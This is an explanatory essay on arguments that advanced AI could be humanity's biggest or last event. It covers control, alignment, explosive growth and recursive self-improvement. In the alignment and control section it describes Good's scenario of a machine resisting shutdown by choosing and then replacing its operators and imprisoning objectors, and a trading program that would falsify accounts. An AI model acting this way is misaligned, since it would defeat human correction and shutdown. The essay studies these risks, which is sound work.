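# Is advanced AI the biggest event in human history, and could it be the last? Arguments about control and succession

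## The 2014 warning and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do work for which people need intelligence. Since the field's earliest days, some researchers have asked what would happen if machines came to do that work better than people. One answer is that the arrival of such machines would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. The best-known statement of this view is *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek that the British newspaper *The Independent* published on 1 May 2014. Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written a leading textbook on AI. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists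 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had won a Nobel prize.

The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine intelligence, prompted the warning. The four feared that filmgoers would dismiss the subject as science fiction, which they thought could be the worst mistake in history. The "biggest event" phrase was a few months older than the film. Russell recalls in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that he used it in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery.

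Their case for "biggest" starts from the claim that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. If AI magnifies that intelligence, nobody can predict what people might achieve, though the end of war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. They also saw no ceiling at the human level, since no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. Russell had given his London audience another argument, in which he compared five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: a catastrophe that kills everyone, a cure for ageing, faster-than-light travel, a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it would help people avoid the catastrophe and attain the long lives and fast travel, if those are possible. Both arguments depend on the assumption that more intelligence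 would keep producing more results, which does not follow simply from intelligence having produced the results so far.

Hawking and colleagues wrote that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might bring the economy great wealth and great dislocation. Further off, machines might outsmart financial markets, out-invent scientists, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot even understand. Only these most distant dangers come close to justifying the word "last". Hawking and colleagues argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

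They wrote that AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and complained that hardly anyone was trying to learn. Humanity would not just promise to leave the lights on if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, but that was more or less its response to AI. They found little serious research outside four non-profit institutes. Three of the writers, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it publicised the article. They called for research but did not estimate how likely the bad outcome was.

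Hawking also warned in 2014 that full AI could spell the end of the human race. A writer in the magazine Prospect saw no particular reason to give such views much credence, since Hawking was no expert in AI. That objection is partly fair, but the phrase "biggest event in human history" came from Russell, who was an expert. Hawking later softened it. In *LCFI Launch*, a speech at the opening of a Cambridge research centre, Hawking (2016) said that AI "could be" the biggest event in the history of "our civilisation", where the 2014 article had "would be" and "human history". The University of Cambridge's report on the speech, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, says he called the rise of AI an event on a par with the industrial revolution, a much weaker claim. Russell kept the stronger wording in his book and used it again in 2021 for the first of his BBC Reith Lectures, which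 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in *Stuart Russell* (2021), lists as "The Biggest Event in Human History".

### Turing, Good and a missing proviso

The worry was more than sixty years old by then. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid out the basic principles of computation, gave a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had written in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine while they could. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments on the forum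 Less Wrong, presents the two passages in sequence.

Turing liked irony, and scholars still dispute how literally to take him. Greater intelligence might give machines the means to take control, but he gave no reason in his remark why they would do so.

In 1959 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he wanted machines that were properly "motivated" and thought there should eventually be only one of them, under the control of the United Nations. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An editor added beneath the essay that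 some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway.

Good published his most famous version three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By this he meant a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. (A later section discusses whether this loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement, would run away.) Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided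 that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later writers have often cut that sentence short. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book, the documentary film-maker James Barrat points out that people usually leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. The *Prospect* article omits the proviso, and so does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the sentence in full in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay in which he set out his idea of a coming break in history.

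The cut changes the claim, because the proviso made Good's promise conditional, much like the 2014 warning. His condition is also odd, because he expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Its advice would be worth having only if it were already docile, and people who did not yet know how to control it might have no independent way of telling whether it was.

Good's opening sentence reflected his belief in 1965 that failing to build the machine would be fatal. Barrat attributes this belief to the dangers of the Cold War and to Good's memory of computers helping to win the Second World War. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued similarly in 1988. He conceded that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but held that a deadly virus or an asteroid will come sooner or later, and that only a fast-growing culture has a chance of surviving such things forever.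 Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's long-time assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in that sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In 1965 he had also called an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. None was built in that time, which is a reason to distrust his forecasts but not his argument about what such a machine could do.

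### Four meanings of "last"

Good wrote about the last invention, and Hawking and colleagues wrote about the last event. "Last" has had at least four meanings in this debate, and evidence that AI would be the last in one sense is often not evidence that it would be the last in the others.

Good meant the last invention that people *need* to make, which would end only the demand for human inventors. In his 1962 essay, machines tackle the hardest problems of science and human scientists play a smaller role, but everyone survives and people still rule through the United Nations. The *Prospect* writer remarked that, if films are any guide, such a machine could instead be the last invention people ever *can* make.

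That darker version usually means human extinction, the death of every human being. This could happen without people losing control of AI or being succeeded by it. Suppose a government orders an AI system to design a pathogen. The system obeys, the pathogen escapes and kills everyone, and the computers stop some weeks later when the power stations fail. People could have shut the system down at any time before they died, and nothing takes their place.

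Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems and cannot regain that ability. This could happen even if everyone stayed alive. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines follow a rule to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They keep people safe, but they interfere in every part of life, lobotomise those who resist, and leave people with no decisions to make. Vinge made a similar point when he wrote that physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility and asked readers to think of the different ways people treat animals.

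Replacement by successors means that other beings take over from humans in carrying on civilisation. Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors by enlarging their minds, and that those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. In that future, humanity would have successors without going extinct. In 1970, Good described a bleaker future in which people become redundant and die out while a society of machines carries on in a complex and interesting way. He added that this would all be pointless if the machines were not conscious, because nobody would be there to be interested. Successionists think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity.

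Hawking and colleagues did not say which of these they meant. "The last event in human history" most naturally suggests extinction, but their argument goes only as far as machines that nobody can control. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further premise, that these machines would do something people could not survive, and a reader can doubt that premise while accepting the rest of the argument.

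### Capability, alignment and control

Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task, a slightly looser version of Good's ultraintelligent machine. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models could succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

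Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want it to aim at. Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop the system, whatever the system prefers. Russell sets a demanding standard for control, describing the problem as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". Hawking raised the question of control in the 2014 article, and in 2016 he described a failure of alignment when he imagined that AI might develop a will in conflict with ours. Researchers still divide the work in roughly this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), an international research agenda, puts assessing the risk of losing control and defining a system's purpose under separate headings.

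A system can be aligned but uncontrolled. For example, a superintelligence might run a country's hospitals and pursue exactly what the patients want for themselves, but be spread across so many computers that nobody could switch it off. Things would go well as long as its goals matched the patients' wishes. If the match was slightly wrong from the start, or if people later changed their minds, their only remedy would be to persuade the system. It might stop when asked, but that would not amount to control, because control has to hold even when the system's goals favor continuing.

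The reverse case is a system that is controlled but misaligned. For example, a share-trading program might aim only to increase the profit shown on its screen, and would falsify the accounts if it could. If its owners check every trade against independent records and can cut its power at any moment, its bad aims do little harm for now.

It is unclear how long such an arrangement would last. In 1970 Good considered the suggestion that people could always switch off an ultraintelligent machine, and described how the machine might prevent this. It could recommend whom to appoint as its operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could ridicule anyone who objected, and later imprison them. A sensible manager might accept the early recommendations. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation"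 of the machines, just as they should with politicians. On his view, people could keep control of a machine much cleverer than themselves only if it were also aligned.

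## How AI could change the world more than farming or industry did

Hawking and colleagues called AI the biggest event in human history without saying how to measure an event's size. At least four measures are possible: how fast the economy grew afterwards, how many people it could support, how well they lived, and how much the event determined what came later. Two past events stand out on all four. In the agricultural revolution, from about 10,000 BC, people began to grow their food. In the industrial revolution, which began in Britain and ran from roughly 1760 to 1830, they began to make goods with powered machines.

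### Farming and industry compared

Growth can be measured by doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double its output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted estimates of world output since two million BC to a series of periods, each with a steady growth rate. While people lived by hunting and gathering, output doubled about every 230,000 years. Once farming dominated, from about 4700 BC, it doubled every 860 years, and in the twentieth century it doubled every 15 years. On these figures, farming made growth about 270 times faster, and industry made it almost 60 times faster again.

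Under farming, almost all the growth went into a larger population. By 1730 world output was about 180 times what hunting alone would have yielded, but population had grown nearly as fast and most people still lived close to subsistence. The blog Cold Takes guesses that average quality of life fell, as more people came to live under rigid hierarchies or in slavery.

Industry raised population and living standards together. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* cites estimates that world output per person was between 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) from ancient times until 1800, and 6,539 dollars in 2000. Average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years throughout the earlier period. The Black Death and other catastrophes lowered it only briefly. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak.

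The Industrial Revolution was slower than its name suggests. The economist N. F. R. Crafts estimated that British income per person rose by only a quarter between 1760 and 1830, then by 60% in the next thirty years, according to Econlib. Someone looking at the income figures in 1800, forty years in, could have concluded that little was happening.

Both revolutions also became irreversible. Farmers soon became too numerous to live by hunting, and states without industry could rarely defend themselves against states that had it.

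The ancient figures are weak. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, calculated early output from population, so for most of history the output and population figures are nearly the same evidence. A contributor to the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a statistical model of this history, conceded that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. The broad comparison still holds, because no plausible error could close the gap between doubling times of 860 years and 15 years, but the data can't support precise extrapolations. In Hanson's preferred version of his model, another such transition would bring a doubling time of one to three weeks, an estimate based on three earlier cases.

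### Labour that can be copied

The case that AI would change the world more than either revolution did builds on the 2014 argument about intelligence. If human intelligence produced farming and industry, intelligent machines could produce further inventions in every field. AI programs can also be copied onto as many computers as their owner can buy, while a skilled person takes twenty years or more to raise and train, so output and research would no longer depend on the number of people.

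*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) connects this to the long-run record of economic growth. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. The loop broke in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Growth has not sped up since the early twentieth century, and the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times that fell to 15 years by 1975 and then lengthened to 20 or more. AI could close the loop again, because extra output would pay for extra AI workers, who would have more ideas.

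Davidson calls economic growth of more than 30% a year "explosive". An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years and becomes about 700 times larger in 25 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out a condition under which growth would keep accelerating. Their model starts from

Y = A × K^β

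where Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers once AI can replace human labour. The exponent β measures how much output rises when only the machines multiply. Research improves technology, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is investment in research, λ measures how well extra research pays off, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates without limit if

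β + λ/φ > 1

Evidence from the United States suggests that λ/φ is about 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter. If AI can do all the work, doubling the machines should double output, so β is 1 and β + λ/φ is 1.32. Doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2.5, and reinvesting that output allows an even larger increase next time. While the economy still needs people, whom investors cannot manufacture, β is only about 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, so each round of reinvestment yields less than the one before. The same condition can therefore explain why growth was steady in the past century and why it might explode after full automation.

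Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that growth could pass 30% without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that hardware as powerful as a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy would have to invest about a fifth of its output, as many already do. The calculation is weakest in its estimate of the brain's computing power, since an AI worker might need far more or far less. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

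A good deal depends on which work AI takes over. In one case that Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider, machines make all the goods while technology goes on improving at its old pace. Output is then simply A × K, and it grows at the rate

g + sA − δ

where g is the rate at which technology improves, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, a fifth of output goes into investment, each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out. Growth would start at 5% and take about seventy years to reach 30%.

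If AI does all the research as well, output in their model becomes infinite at a finite date. In a simplified version, technology follows dA/dt = A^(1+p), which reaches infinity at time 1/(p × A₀^p), where A₀ is the starting level of technology. This happens only if p is positive, meaning that technology's growth rate rises as technology improves. If ideas get harder to find, p may be zero or negative. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI might be better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas there are to find. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is best read as growth that speeds up until something outside the equations stops it.

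### If a tenth of the work still needs people

A task that AI cannot do could limit how much output grows. Suppose 100 workers are split evenly across ten tasks, and every finished product needs one unit of each task. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does them instantly and at no cost. All 100 workers can move to the remaining task, so total output rises tenfold. However fast the AI becomes, output can rise no further unless people get better at that last task. In general, if a fraction h of the work still needs people and nothing can substitute for it, output can rise to at most 1/h times its original level.

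A tenfold rise would still be enormous. It takes 78 years at 3% annual growth but would take less than nine at 30%, after which growth would fall back. A bottleneck of this size therefore limits how long an explosion could last, but does not prevent one. If only a hundredth of the work needed people, the limit would be a hundredfold. The limit is also higher if other tasks can partly replace the missing ones. Economists measure this scope for substitution by a number σ, which is 0 when nothing can replace a missing task and reaches 1 when no task is essential. If h is the share of work that needs people, the limit is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), or about 27-fold when h is a tenth and σ is 0.3.

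The projected gains are much more modest if AI takes over less of the economy and other workers stay in their current jobs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) imagine machines that do, infinitely well, all the mental work that now earns about a third of national income. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of income that the automated work now earns and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Output grows by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 but more than triples if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has been able to measure in an economy full of AI workers.

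Some historical evidence supports the bottleneck argument. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the economist Charles Jones. An office computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has not sped up.

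Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical data behind these simulations is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

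Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas firms would pay most for progress on the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out workers that investors can manufacture, though AI is starting to fill that role in software. Coey admits that it is far easier to suggest these changes than to build a model that includes them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation might come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

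### Small estimates and "normal technology"

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated a far smaller effect in 2024. He multiplied the share of work that AI would profitably take over within ten years, a little under 5%, by the average cost saving, about 14%. The result would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of evidence and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates cover tools like those of the early 2020s, which helped with work that people already did. They leave out AI that does research or replaces workers outright, so neither bears much on human-level AI.

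Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they accept that AI could transform the economy. But they expect this to take decades, because companies have to turn an invention into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Caution and regulation slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill.

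The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors and other professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A deeper weakness in the comparison with electricity is that people had to do all the work of reorganising factories around electric motors, whereas human-level AI could redesign a factory itself. It would still have to wait for construction and regulatory approval.

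### The evidence of 2026

AI has already overtaken the normal pace of discovery in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of results by AI, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Together with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this is strong evidence that machines can supply the intelligence behind discovery. It also suggests that there were still many discoveries within reach, at least in mathematics. But mathematics needs almost nothing except thought. A proof requires no clinical trial, mine or building permit, and a computer can often check it. Progress on medicines or power stations could be much slower even if the AI were just as clever.

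Studies of AI's effect on employment have had mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

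None of these studies shows machines replacing workers on a large scale, but they can't rule it out for later. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy that will eventually automate every task looks the same for 75 years as one that never will. Today's job figures may be about as poor a guide to later changes as British incomes were in 1800.

### A large event or a decisive one

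Even explosive growth would not make AI a decisive event, meaning one that settles which of several possible futures comes about in a way that later generations cannot reverse. Human extinction would be decisive even if output had hardly changed beforehand. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI because every link in a chain has to improve, but they may speed up the dangers because an attacker needs to break only one link. A criminal using AI that is superhuman at programming might bring down the financial system long before the same AI had doubled anyone's income.

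*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion along much the same line. Some experts expect AI to take over much or nearly all human work but leave a recognisable economy, with no extinction and no permanent ruler. Others expect whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate every rival. A third group expects people to lose control of superintelligence and end up powerless or dead. People in all three groups could agree on a growth forecast for the next ten years.

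The debate among philosophers over whether the present is a decisive time in history extends beyond AI. Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought people would soon have much greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors, and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if they acted wisely for a few centuries.

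In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill was sceptical that this is the most influential century. He judges how influential a time is by how much good someone could do by spending resources then, instead of saving them for later. If humanity lasts a million years, a century picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential, so only very strong evidence should persuade anyone that it is this one. People also keep learning, so later generations may know better what to do with their resources. MacAskill does accept that the present is unusual, because growth like today's cannot go on for long. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in ten thousand years, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

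Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, replied that the starting odds should favour early centuries, since humanity can go extinct or commit itself irreversibly only once. That seems right, but it raises the odds for every early century, not just this one. Singling out this century requires a specific reason, and AI is one of the main candidates.

By MacAskill's standard, farming may not have been very influential. It changed nearly everything, but it arose independently in several parts of the world, and no village could have prevented it or done much to choose its consequences. AI could be different if its makers, or the systems themselves, could make its goals permanent. A program can be copied exactly and does not age, so the values built into it might outlast any dynasty or constitution. That would depend on whether people could still change the system later, a factor no growth model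 includes.

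## Whether AI that improves AI would run ahead of people

Whether people could still change an AI system later depends partly on how soon something more capable replaces it. In recursive self-improvement, the modern version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI. Researchers at AI companies invent training methods, write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and decide what to try next. Nearly all of this happens on computers, so AI could take it over without robots or new factories.

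Suppose a company has an AI system that does research about as well as its staff, and runs thousands of copies of it. The copies find a training method that gives the same ability for half the computation. The company can now train a better system, or run twice as many copies on the same chips. Either way, it has more research capacity. Whether the next discovery comes sooner depends on how much harder it is to make than the last one.

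### A threshold at r = 1

The research group Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates this loop while holding the number of chips fixed, so that any acceleration has to come from software. A simple version of the model needs only two equations. Let R be all the research done so far and S the quality of the software. With suitable units,

S = R^r

dR/dt = S

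The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the research makes the software about 2.3 times as good. The second equation expresses the assumption that AI does all the research, so research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the software.

Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new research as the one before. But software that is 2^r times as good does the work, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r). Calculus gives the same answer. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dR/dt = R^r, and the time to get from R to 2R is

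T(R) = R^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r)

Replacing R with 2R multiplies this by 2^(1−r). (When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the tenth would take about three and a half months, and all ten would take less than six years. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. With the same first year, the tenth would take six and a half years, and all ten would take about thirty years. The threshold is 1 because at that value the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work. Below it, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

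The same ratio, λ/φ, was about 0.32 in the model of economic growth, so returns to research would have to be roughly three times as high in software as in the whole economy for the loop to accelerate on fixed hardware.

Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and a sixth as long at the top. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But that paper and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they do not support the conclusion independently.

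Those estimates are hard to make because companies were adding chips and researchers while they improved their software, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the data weak and the models misspecified. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. A central estimate of 1.2 is therefore too uncertain to predict an explosion, though it is a good reason to take the possibility seriously.

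Automation could be fast and harmful even if r were below 1. Forethought's model includes an initial speed-up when AI first takes over from human researchers. If research suddenly went eight times faster and then gradually slowed down, the company could still make several years' progress in the first year.

### What could hold the loop back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and even a million brilliant copies would get little done if they all had to share the same few chips. If the model counts thinking and experiments as equally important, then with a fixed number of chips, research speed rises only with the square root of software quality, and the threshold for r moves from 1 to 2. With r at 1.2, the loop would slow down, with each doubling taking 1.32 times as long as the last.

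Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this. According to the online summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software that is twice as good also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the threshold returns to 1. That works for experiments on small models, but less well for methods that must be tested on the largest models, because those tests grow with the models.

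Diminishing returns are already part of r, but r may fall as the easy ideas run out. Software improvement must also have a limit, since every program needs some computation to do useful work. The distance to that limit is another main parameter of Forethought's model. Reaching the limit would end the acceleration, but a large change could come first. With r at 1.2, ten doublings of research would make software about 4,000 times as good, though nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

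Training takes time too. Companies build a language model in two main stages, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of notes on LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. If each run took four months, a company could train at most three generations in a row in a year, however clever its researchers were.

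More efficient methods would shorten the runs, but a company that uses the whole gain to shorten a run doesn't get a stronger model from it. Companies can also improve a model without repeating the pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Training time therefore limits the loop less strictly than the length of a pretraining run suggests.

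The limit on AI improving AI with the best evidence behind it is research judgement, the ability to choose which questions are worth asking and decide whether a surprising result means anything. The testing organisation METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as is often the case with a new research direction.

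The stronger reply is that AI's judgement is improving too, since METR found progress on tasks that are hard to score. If it keeps improving, poor judgement will delay the loop but not stop it. A weaker reply is that AI could make up for poor judgement by trying far more ideas, but each failed idea would worsen the shortage of computing power.

### How much research AI can do

Nobody can yet measure r in a company where AI does nearly all the research, because no such company exists. The available figures concern either how much research AI can do or how fast the models are improving.

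METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. The figure of 27 hours for today's public models comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

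METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Long horizons are especially uncertain because METR has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

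Some doublings of the AI time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons leave out most of the difficulties of real research, where instructions are vague and nobody has prepared a correct answer. OpenAI's records of its own work provide some of the missing evidence. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few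 hours at most in ordinary use, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Performance was also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

The gap grows when the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work, which was only about twelve minutes by Naam's numbers. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a company can't leave a long project to agents that need correcting every fifteen minutes.

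OpenAI takes a more optimistic view. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

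In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking even if the exact figures are doubtful, since Anthropic used ratings from its own models. But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if the work it leads matters less.

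### Whether progress is speeding up

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more. This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

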